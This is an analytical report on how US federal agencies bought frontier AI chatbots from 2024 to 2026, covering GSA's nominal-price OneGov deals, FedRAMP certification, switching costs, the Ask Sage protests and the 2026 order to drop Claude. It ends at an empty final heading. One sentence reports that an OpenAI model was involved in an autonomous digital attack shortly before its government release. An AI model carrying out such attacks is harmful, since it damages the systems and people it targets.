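# Frontier AI companies in US government operations, 2024 to 2026, and the dependence it creates

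## How the US government buys AI, and what dependence would mean

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta, which owns Facebook. Between 2024 and 2026 they became suppliers to much of the US government. They sold chatbots to civilian agencies, signed contracts with the military and built data centres with official backing. Governments have always relied on private suppliers, usually without harm. But the US government is also deciding how to regulate these companies, and it may find that hard if it cannot do without them.

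Agencies mostly buy AI with their own budgets, often on terms that a central office has negotiated. For civilian agencies, that office is the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA (2025) reported that it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts. That year it began OneGov, a programme to negotiate one software price for all agencies. At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office brings commercial models to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that OpenAI was working closely with that office to add more of its models to the platform.

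The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's staff that oversees spending and management across the executive branch. OMB issues them as numbered memoranda, which agencies have to follow. On its *Buy SI* page, the starting point for an agency that wants a chatbot, GSA ties its current deals to two of these memoranda: M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

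### From a model to a civil servant's screen

Four steps, which overlap in practice, are normally needed before a civil servant can use a commercial model at work. The supplier obtains a security certification, GSA lists the product on a contract that any agency can order from, an agency places an order, and that agency's officials permit the product on its systems.

The certification comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Chatbots fall under it because the text a civil servant types goes to computers run by the supplier or a cloud company. FedRAMP assesses how well those systems protect data, but does not assess the quality of the model's answers. It used to sort services into low, moderate and high levels, and in mid-2026 it replaced these with four classes.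 *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches Class B to the old low level, C to moderate and D to high. Class A is new, and is for suppliers that plan to earn a higher certification later. FedRAMP also stopped calling its approval an "authorization", because people kept confusing it with the separate permission that each agency gives.

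Officials in both recent administrations tried to shorten the wait for this approval. Under President Biden, GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) promised up to twelve AI services an early start on the normal process. Under President Trump, FedRAMP built a new process, called 20x, which relies on automated checks and measured results instead of long written descriptions. In August 2025 FedRAMP opened a faster route for chatbots that met five conditions (FedRAMP 2025). A product needed the controls that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on, and had to keep each customer's data separate. It also had to be on GSA's main contract already and be able to qualify within two months. Finally, it needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the CIO Council, a body of the agencies' technology chiefs. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on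 the list.

Under the demand condition, products that agencies already wanted went to the front of the queue and got extra help from FedRAMP before and after approval, so early popularity made later sales easier. The advantage was modest and did not keep other companies out. The regular pipeline for Class C opened on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). That November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to come through it with a full certification. At that time, ChatGPT held a pilot certification in Class C and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B, while some Anthropic products were still going through the process.

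A certification covers a service, and the models inside the service can change. In August 2026, agencies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already approved. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came only weeks after one of those models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. An approved supplier can deliver a better model as an update, while a newcomer with an equally good model has to start the certification process from the beginning.

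The second step is a place on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of long-term contracts. GSA negotiates terms with each supplier, and agencies then order from the catalogue instead of drawing up a new contract each time. In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which also opened them to state and local governments. ChatGPT was listed before it had security approval, because the fast lane required a listing. A listing doesn't commit any agency to buy or give the supplier exclusive rights, but these listings came with a political condition. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quoted Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's buying arm, as saying when the companies were added that GSA was focused on models free from "ideological bias". That phrase came from the White House's AI Action Plan, published the month before.

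Agencies can order AI tools in several ways. For Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, GSA sends them to a reseller, a firm that handles federal sales for the software maker. They can order Perplexity's product on GSA Advantage, the government's online shop. Some offers charge cents per agency, while others discount metered use. In November 2026, state, local, territorial and tribal governments could buy Claude and ChatGPT under these offers, but not Gemini or Grok. Agencies can also buy through a cloud provider. OpenAI and Anthropic reached federal customers through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services while they waited for FedRAMP approval, according to FedScoop. GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where agencies can evaluate AI tools. GSAi, the chatbot it gave its own staff in March 2025, already included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

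How an agency buys AI affects how hard it is to change suppliers. On a platform that offers several models, the agency may only need to select a different one. An agency that keeps its files in one company's product and has built its work around it would have to move those files and change how its staff work. An agency that bought through a cloud provider may find that it cannot leave that provider.

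The last step is the authorization to operate, the agency's formal decision to run the service and accept the risk. The agency considers FedRAMP's certification but still makes this decision itself. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, requires agencies to submit a copy of the authorization letter. GSA encourages agencies to build on an authorization that another agency has already granted, which saves work but also favours products that other agencies already use. Agencies do not have to wait for certification to be complete, since GSA accepts suppliers that are still obtaining it.

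Officials can say no at each of these steps. FedRAMP can withhold a certification, GSA can decline to list a product, and any agency can refuse to run it. A company that has passed every step has a head start over one that has not, but the government sets the conditions for keeping that lead.

### The rules from 2024 to December 2026

Much of this system dates from the Biden administration. In 2024 OMB issued M-24-10 on using AI, M-24-15 on speeding up FedRAMP and M-24-18 on buying AI, and in October Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25 for defence and intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's central AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025. That April OMB replaced its memoranda on use and purchase with M-25-21 and M-25-22. In July 2025 the AI Action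 Plan urged agencies to use more AI, and Trump signed an order against federal use of models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. He issued two more directives in June 2026. One was a security order that included a request for a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose their models. The other replaced Biden's national security memorandum, ExecutiveGov reported. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interpreted the two directives as a more cautious stance after a period of relatively few constraints on the companies. By December 2026 GSA had active offers from every company named above except Meta, and OpenAI had agreed to a contract through 2028 with usage-based payment, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

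Federal pages from late 2026 use "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to say "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The official reason is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The White House also objected that the old name made the tools sound like mere copies of human thinking, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

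The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" (SI) covers whatever the law already defines as AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The official usage is easy to misread because AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies have also adopted the new term unevenly. GSA's *Buy SI* page still has a table titled "Available AI Solutions and Pricing".

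### Three claims about dependence

The worry about all this buying rests on three claims: adoption leads to switching costs, switching costs give a supplier bargaining power, and bargaining power changes policy. Each sounds reasonable, but adoption changes policy this way only when all three hold. If each claim held in seven out of ten cases where the one before it held, adoption would change policy in only about a third of cases.

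A *switching cost* is the money, time and work a customer loses when it changes supplier. *Vendor lock-in* occurs when those costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. *Dependence* means that the government cannot do a task acceptably, within a useful time, without a particular supplier or group of suppliers. *Influence over policy* is a change in what the government decides that favours a supplier and would not have happened without that supplier's position.

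Heavy use alone meets none of these definitions. For example, an office's staff might use ChatGPT every day but be able to switch to Gemini within a month at little cost. An office can also be locked in without being dependent, if it could switch but would first have to retrain its staff and rebuild its software. Dependence will also vary by task, even within one agency. Staff can summarise their own emails without AI, but they probably can't read a hundred thousand public comments within a week.

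Counts of users and contracts are therefore weak evidence for the first claim. A list of what an agency has to redo when it leaves a vendor (training, links to other software, stored files, security approvals) would be better evidence, and the record of an agency that has actually left would be best. Even figures on use are limited. FedRAMP wrote in a blog post, which Will quotes, that products with pilot certifications had seen wide use across government, but that it lacked the data to demonstrate this.

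To illustrate the second claim, suppose two suppliers offer equally good services, and switching from one to the other would cost an agency $5 million. The incumbent can then charge up to $5 million more than its rival over the life of the contract before the agency gains by leaving. If the rival's service is worth $2 million more to the agency, that margin falls to $3 million. A switching cost therefore gives a supplier power only up to a limit, and a demand that would cost the agency more than leaving should fail. Contract terms that let an agency take its data elsewhere lower that limit. A supplier may also demand less than it could because it wants the revenue or fears what officials could do to the rest of its business. Terms that an agency accepted against its wishes would be evidence of the supplier's power. A higher price at renewal is weak evidence, since an introductory offer may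 have expired.

The third claim is the hardest to test because it depends on what officials would have decided if they didn't need the supplier. A supplier has influence only if that need changes a decision other than the purchase itself, such as a safety rule, so an agency overpaying for software isn't enough. The people who need the software often don't make the policy, so an agency technology office's dependence on a supplier may have little effect on Congress or the White House.

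Companies also get what they want for reasons other than dependence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Such an administration would be expected to regulate lightly with or without dependence. Much stronger evidence that dependence gives companies influence would be a decision that went against officials' declared preferences, with records in which they worry about losing a supplier. The June 2026 directives are weak evidence against this influence. If Klare is right that they were a turn towards caution, that turn came about ten months after the chatbots entered GSA's catalogue.

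Dependence on one AI company and dependence on the few frontier companies as a group need separate tests. GSA lists four competing frontier products, and no single company has much power over an agency that can swap one for another. The same agency may still be unable to do its work if it loses access to all of them. A platform with several models reduces dependence on any one company but not on the group. Reducing dependence on the group would take models that the government can run itself, or staff who can still do the work by hand.

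The industry as a whole would also gain influence differently from a single company. A single company can bargain over its own contract, but a joint threat to withhold service is hard to imagine because the companies are rivals, and each gains when another loses a customer. On matters where their interests coincide, as they might on electricity for data centres or liability for harm, no company has to threaten anything, because officials who believe the government cannot manage without the industry may hold back from burdening it. Such restraint leaves few records and will be much harder to detect than one company winning a better contract.

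## One-dollar offers to federal agencies and the prices that followed

In August 2025 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 a year per agency, regardless of the number of users. The government had earlier contracted to pay $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have owed about $1.9 million a year. By November, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity had also made nominal-price offers.

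The first of these offers expired in autumn 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic then began charging for use. Their renewals are the first real evidence of whether a year of almost free access left agencies in a weak bargaining position.

### What a dollar bought

| Product | Price per agency | Start | End | Who could buy | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Federal agencies | 50% off tokens, October 2026 to December 2028 |
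| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | August 2025 | 31 October 2026 | Federal bodies in all three branches | 40% off tokens, October 2026 to January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 | August 2025 | 28 February 2027 | Federal agencies | Offer still running |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | September 2025 | March 2027 | Federal agencies | Offer still running |
| Enterprise Pro (Perplexity) | $0.25 | November 2025 | March or April 2027 | Federal agencies | Offer still running |

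The *Buy SI* page gives Perplexity's end date as March 2027, but GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's main catalogue, gives it as 30 April. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also counted Meta among the companies with OneGov deals, but GSA's current price table does not list Meta.

The nominal prices covered additional users under all these offers, but agencies often had to pay more for extra capability. OpenAI gave agencies unlimited use of its advanced models for 60 days, after which they could buy credits, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, published by Carahsoft, the reseller for several of these offers. Carahsoft also listed paid training and support. It was the exclusive seller of the $1 Claude deal, which its purchase guide limited to the Haiku and Sonnet models, excluding Anthropic's larger Opus line. xAI supplied engineers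 to help agencies set up Grok, and GSA described a path from the 42-cent product to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

Claude cost $1 per agency, although some reports say $1 per user. GSA announced "Access for $1 Per Agency" in August 2025, and Carahsoft's guide, in a version that ran to the end of September 2026, has "Price per organization". A year after the announcement, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gave the price as $1 per user and cited GSA's website. Other trade coverage used the same figure. GSA's website is unreliable on the unit, because its OneGov catalogue at one point also listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, although GSA had announced that offer as $1 per agency. GSA might have changed the unit for Claude's final month, but that would be odd for so short an extension. For an agency with 10,000 users, the price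 would be $1 or $10,000, and both are tiny next to $1.9 million.

### From a flat fee to a meter

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Agencies pay half OpenAI's normal price for the tokens they use. GSA announced that they would owe no platform fee and have no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month, Will reported. An agency whose staff rarely use ChatGPT will therefore still pay very little.

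Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount and no minimum spend. The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software call the model. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) said that agencies buying through cloud providers would get the same discount within months.

Google kept its price at 47 cents, and GSA extended that offer in September and again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's own platform, USAi, was free to agencies in February 2026, according to an earlier version of GSA's price table. GSA now charges them a platform fee plus the cost of use.

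Agencies had little notice of these changes. In August, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) found no public renewal plan for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, all due to expire at the end of September. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms 20 days before the old ones ended, and Anthropic's four days before. Google's offer lapsed on a Sunday in November, and the extension appeared on GSA's website the following Tuesday. Few agencies could compare suppliers and move their work in that time, but they could fall back on Gemini and Grok, which were still available for cents.

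On its OneGov page, GSA promises every agency the same starting price, and agencies may negotiate further on their own orders. GSA does not promise there the stronger term of *most-favoured pricing*, under which a customer pays no more than any other customer of the same supplier. The page also has no rule on what usage data a supplier must give an agency, or on how the supplier may use that data to set the next price. GSA keeps the details of each agreement in a discount sheet that only government users can open, so stronger terms may exist there.

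At renewal, both sides can use usage data to see what the agency relies on. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base later prices on usage during the promotion. He thought this would let the government see the costs behind the prices. The usage data would also give a supplier a good idea of which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

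The published discounts are percentages, so they do not fix the price of a token. If OpenAI raised its normal price by a quarter, an agency paying half price would also pay a quarter more. But this form of discount gives agencies some protection. Private customers pay the normal price, so OpenAI could not raise it to take advantage of dependent agencies without also charging private customers more and losing some of them.

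Metered use is harder to budget for than a flat fee. The analyst firm Gartner finds costs hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens (cited in Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Forrester, another analyst firm, has warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at the normal price. At half price, the agency pays $600,000 a year. Now suppose 500 of them begin running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and each uses 50 times as many tokens as before. The annual bill rises to about $2.1 million, although the number of users and the discount are the same. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. A limit controls the bill, but staff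 who reach it may lose the tool in the middle of their work.

### What the adoption and savings figures count

GSA's figure of 3.5 million federal employees is a count of people with access. In May 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for IT products, said more than 120 orders had brought the technology, "or availability", to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop. One 42-cent order for Grok opens it to everyone in an organisation, including people who never log in.

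OpenAI's figure is less clear. A spokesperson told FedScoop in August 2026 that the company had more than 1 million users across federal, state and local government. A month later, MeriTalk reported that OpenAI described more than 1 million government employees as having access, which is a different measure. Neither figure separates federal staff from state and local staff. OpenAI's announcement also mentioned 23 million people, which is roughly the whole public-sector workforce that the new deal could reach.

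Anthropic reported in October 2026 that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. It also said that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These figures are more informative than GSA's because they track actual use. But without a starting number, the growth rates don't show how much federal work now runs on Claude, since usage can easily grow 20-fold from a few small trials.

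GSA credits the AI offers with $1.4 billion of the $1.68 billion that OneGov has saved. Its announcements don't include the formula, but GSA is probably comparing the nominal price with what the same access would have cost at normal or previously contracted rates. The $1.4 billion figure is consistent with this, as it comes to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees, or roughly two ChatGPT licences at the old price of $191.

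If that reading is right, much of the $1.4 billion is money that agencies would never have spent. For example, an office of 1,000 people that used to pay for 100 licences at $191 each has cut its spending by $19,100. If GSA counts a licence for everyone in the office, the saving becomes $191,000. The value of the other 900 licences depends on whether employees use them.

Anthropic expects the discounts in its new agreement, which follows its $1 offer, to save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the normal price, the estimate implies that governments will use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at normal rates and pay about $1.5 billion for it. Some of that money would come from states and cities.

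### Trial offers and penetration pricing

GSA presents the nominal prices as a way for agencies to test products. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its buying arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This is a sensible aim, because an agency needs to try a chatbot to learn whether it will help its lawyers or its call centre, and a full federal purchase is an expensive way to find out. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said the deals had helped his agency prove the value of AI, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Smeltzer added that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

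But an agency benefits from a trial only if it is ready to stop using a product that disappoints. GSA recommends that agencies start with a small group of users and measure the results. A flat price per agency gives them less reason to start small, because adding users costs nothing extra. The published figures count orders placed but not how many agencies tried a product and then turned it down, which would be a much better test of GSA's case.

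Suppliers may charge so little as a form of *penetration pricing*, which means selling cheaply at first, often below cost, to win customers who will pay more later. OpenAI has not described its offer that way, though its spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme had helped agencies "plan for continued use". Any company that offers trials hopes for that. The concern is how much more it can charge once leaving has become expensive.

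In an illustrative case, a rival would charge $2 million a year, switching would cost the agency $1 million once, and the agency plans two years ahead. The incumbent can then charge up to $2.5 million a year, 25% more than the rival, before switching would save the agency money. In general, the most the incumbent can add per year is the switching cost divided by the number of years over which the agency plans.

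The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. An agency that plans four years ahead would tolerate only 12.5% extra, since it can spread the cost of leaving over more time, while one that must decide a year at a time would tolerate 50%. If the rival paid for half of the move, the limit over two years would drop from 25% to 12.5%. If the rival gave its product away for those two years, the incumbent could charge at most $500,000 a year, far below the ordinary price. Gemini's 47-cent price puts similar pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, though for now only until February 2027.

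Customers do not always lose from penetration pricing. In the example, the incumbent can collect at most $1 million extra over two years. If several suppliers foresee this, they will compete for the first sale by offering discounts of up to that amount. The agency then pays too little at first and too much later, and might break even. It loses if the early discount is smaller than the later extra charge, or if its usage grows so much that switching suppliers costs far more than anyone expected.

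Contract terms can reduce the risk. The most useful term is a price for later years, agreed while the agency can still choose another supplier. The $1 offers had no public price for later years, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's new discounts run for more than two years. A contract with no minimum spend also lets an agency move its work gradually without paying for capacity it no longer uses. Some OneGov cloud deals waive or halve the fees for moving data out, which makes switching cheaper. GSA's rules also require agencies to follow normal ordering procedures, including getting quotes, when they buy through OneGov. Agencies can still award some contracts without competition, as the health department did with one to Anthropic.

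Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, is among the main critics of the nominal prices. She argued in a March 2026 paper, which FedScoop quoted, that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". She pointed out that federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for this reason. The autumn renewals don't support the strongest version of her prediction. Two suppliers accepted discounts of 40% and 50% with no minimum spend after a year of growing use, and a third kept its nominal price. But these were the first renewals, and all three companies still had a lot of government business to win. A supplier that wanted to exploit its position would probably wait until agencies had built more work around its product.

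### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The federal government has accepted a similar promotion before. In November 2024, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on an offer Microsoft made after a series of cyberattacks on federal agencies, including the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. President Biden asked technology companies for help in the summer of 2021, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

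Many federal employees then used Microsoft's G3 licence. The company's best security tools came only with the G5, which cost nearly 60% more at retail. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the upgrade, but officials objected to the price and already had other suppliers for some of the same functions. Under the new offer, agencies got the G5 security tools free for up to a year. Microsoft also sent consultants to install them and train staff.

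Former salespeople told ProPublica that the consultants were essential. An earlier free trial had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft hoped, because even free software takes work to install. Once the consultants had done that work, agencies were unlikely to undo it. A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which customers would start paying when the offer ended. Salespeople also advised agencies to drop competing security products because the G5 made them redundant.

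Every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after renewals in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded as well. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business as a result. The salespeople had also expected the upgrades to lead agencies to use more of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where charges rise with use.

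Microsoft rejected this account of its motives. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration. He said agencies had no obligation to buy, were free to use other suppliers, and kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had evaluated products from several suppliers before choosing the G5. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, denied any favouritism towards Microsoft.

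Some lawyers thought the offer might have broken the law. One argued that free products could count as improper gifts from a contractor, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Another thought the offer might have violated antitrust law by shutting out rivals before they could compete. Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (December 2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into Microsoft's bundling. Microsoft denied wrongdoing.

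The case is good evidence that free trials can turn into lasting federal sales. It is weaker evidence of lock-in, because the SolarWinds attack had also made agencies more willing to pay for security, and the same customers might have bought the G5 without a trial. ProPublica's account also relies on eight former employees, most anonymous, and the best-known now works for Trellix. Still, their description of how the product became hard to remove is detailed and matches the forecasts that a Microsoft manager requested.

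Microsoft was in a stronger position in 2021 than any chatbot supplier was in 2025, because its software was already on most federal desks and the free product was an upgrade to a licence that agencies held. The chatbot suppliers made their offers at about the same time and at nearly the same price. Only Google, which also sells office tools, could partly claim that its product came with software agencies already used. The chatbot suppliers' help with installation was closer to Microsoft's 2021 offer. xAI provided engineers and Anthropic technical support, while OpenAI brought in two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, to help with deployment and training, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. Microsoft is now in OneGov, where GSA lists its Copilot assistant as free for the first year and a 70% discount on upgrading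 from G3 to G5.

### The Ask Sage protests

The main legal challenge to the $1 deals came from Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services to government. On 15 August 2025 it protested the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. It soon protested Google's deal too, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

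Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, was chief executive of Ask Sage, which stood to lose sales to the nearly free products. He argued that federal rules require commercial products to be sold at catalogue or market prices, and that a dollar for unlimited users was neither. He also objected that the deals lasted one year and set no clear price after that, which he said would lock agencies in.

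Ask Sage also said the products lacked the security approvals needed for sensitive government data, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Chaillan added that agencies would still have to pay regular fees for secure versions of the models. The protest noted that GSA had promised to deal directly with software makers under OneGov but had used a reseller.

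GAO dismissed the protest over the $1 ChatGPT offer on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether the price was lawful. Carahsoft already had a long-term GSA contract covering products from more than 300 companies, and GSA said these had included ChatGPT since June 2024. GSA therefore only had to change the price list to create the offer. GAO treated that change as the administration of an existing contract, which it does not review (*Ask Sage, Inc*, 2025).

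An exception covers changes beyond the scope of the original contract, since the government should normally open such work to competition. But only an *interested party* can use it, meaning a company that bid or could bid for the contract itself. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft under the same contract, so GAO regarded it as a supplier to the contractor, even though it was competing with OpenAI for the same customers. GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest on the same day in nearly identical terms.

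Chaillan called the arrangement an exploitation of loopholes and predicted that it would waste billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). That amount is hard to assess, but the decisions leave rivals with little recourse at GAO when GSA makes a nominal-price offer by changing the price list of a reseller that also carries the rivals' products. The security complaint is weaker now that ChatGPT and several of its competitors have gained federal certifications. The complaint about later prices held up better, because agencies that ordered ChatGPT when the offer opened in August 2025 waited almost 13 months to learn what they would pay next.

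## How hard it is for an agency to change supplier

A supplier can charge more at renewal if leaving would cost the agency more. Agencies can replace an ordinary chatbot within days if they already have another one. Replacing the model inside a larger system takes longer, probably months, and no agency appears to have published what such a change cost. The best evidence comes from early 2026, when agencies that had no plans to drop Anthropic's Claude had to find out how quickly they could. On 27 February, President Trump sided with the Pentagon in a dispute with Anthropic and ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

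### What an agency has to redo

The chat window is the easiest part to replace. All the main chatbots accept typed questions and uploaded documents and return text, so someone who uses Claude to shorten memos can switch to Gemini the same day. Switching gets harder as an agency builds more around the chat window.

A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do, and staff who repeat a task may spend weeks refining one. Models differ in how literally they follow instructions and how they lay out an answer, so a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with Gemini. This matters most where other software reads the answer, because a small change in layout can break the next step. *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026) cites research in which prompts tuned to one model did not transfer directly to another, but those prompts were made of numbers learned in training, which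 are much less portable than instructions in plain English. For written prompts, the main work is testing. An agency that has kept a few hundred past questions with good answers can run the questions through the new model and see within days which tasks no longer work.

Changing supplier usually costs more when a chatbot is connected to the agency's data. Many workplace chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches an organisation's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question. The search relies on a separate *embedding model*, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, so an agency that changes its embedding model has to process every document again. It can avoid this by keeping the embedding model and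 replacing only the model that writes the answers. If the supplier also stores the documents and runs the search, the agency has less choice, because it has to rebuild those parts and reconnect each application.

Staff also have to unlearn habits. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and regular users learn which answers to check twice, as Scientific American described in an article on the Pentagon's move away from Claude. After a switch, they may check the wrong things and miss new errors. An agency can estimate the cost of retraining from the hours it takes, but losses from missed errors are harder to estimate and could be larger.

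Security approval adds almost no delay if the agency already runs a second approved product. Otherwise the replacement needs certification and authorization, which can take longer than all the technical work. A specialist told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Switching was generally easier for civilian agencies in 2026, because they could get several chatbots at nominal prices through GSA.

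AI agents, which work through many steps and call other software, are probably the most expensive thing to move. An agency that built an agent with one supplier's tools for defining steps, granting permissions and keeping records has to rebuild it elsewhere. It then has to test the whole chain, since small losses of reliability at each step add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 20 steps. If errors are independent, it completes about 82% of tasks without a mistake. If a new model, working from prompts written for the old one, gets each step right 97% of the time, that share falls to 54%, though someone asking single questions would barely notice the difference. The expense of moving agents is still mostly a prediction, since no agency appears to have reported moving a large set of them from one company to another.

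### What agencies did when told to drop Claude

Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's products but allowed six months to phase out existing uses, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Agencies mostly set their own pace in responding. The departments of the Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services confirmed early on that they would comply, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that nearly three weeks after the order, various agencies still had no formal guidance beyond Trump's social media post.

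Treasury had about 100 engineers using Anthropic's products to write code. Within about a week, a spokesman said moving them to alternatives had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The engineers switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing Grok. The claim is plausible because programmers normally keep their code in their own files and can open it with any of these tools. But the Treasury secretary had just publicly announced the change, so a spokesman was unlikely to call it difficult.

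Thousands of State Department staff use StateChat, an internal chatbot, for summarising, drafting and translation. The department had to replace the chatbot's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document described by Defense One (2026). Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after Trump's order, to move them. The department could act this fast because it had designed StateChat to run on several models, and a source told FedScoop that the order proved the design right. GPT-4.1 was worse in one respect, because its training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the Claude version's. Users could make up for some of this by supplying recent documents, but a department that follows world events would still notice the gap.

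Losing Claude mattered little to some other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management was testing Claude in a sandbox and expected no effect on its work. The International Trade Administration had planned to use Claude to automate research reports, but stopped using it. NASA listed two Claude chatbots (a pilot at one centre and a planned tool for sensitive documents at another) and said it would meet the six-month deadline. FedScoop could not establish whether the chatbots had a backup model. The Energy Department, whose laboratories worked with Anthropic on nuclear weapons risk, was still reviewing its contracts in mid-March.

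The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) paused the ban on 26 March, before the slower agencies had to finish switching. GSA (2026) then put Anthropic back on its platforms and its main contract. Swift (2026) reported that by 6 April federal workers were being told they could log in to Claude again. The episode therefore tested how fast agencies could leave simple tools, but it is much weaker evidence about complex systems, which would have needed most of the six months.

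Nobody has estimated the total cost of changing supplier. A contracts lawyer told The Hill that a contractor might have to replace any subcontractor that used Claude, at a cost the contractor had not foreseen when it bid. Another said that contractors could ask for an *equitable adjustment*, a higher payment when the government changes the terms of a job. Neither gave an amount. Some of the cost would therefore fall on contracts that do not mention chatbots, and it will be hard to find in any budget.

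At least one agency ordered Claude after the injunction, although it could have chosen another supplier. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July. The Energy Department first bought Claude in 2024, and its top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. If staff prefer one product that strongly, its supplier has some bargaining power even where switching is easy.

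### Elsa's move from Claude to Gemini

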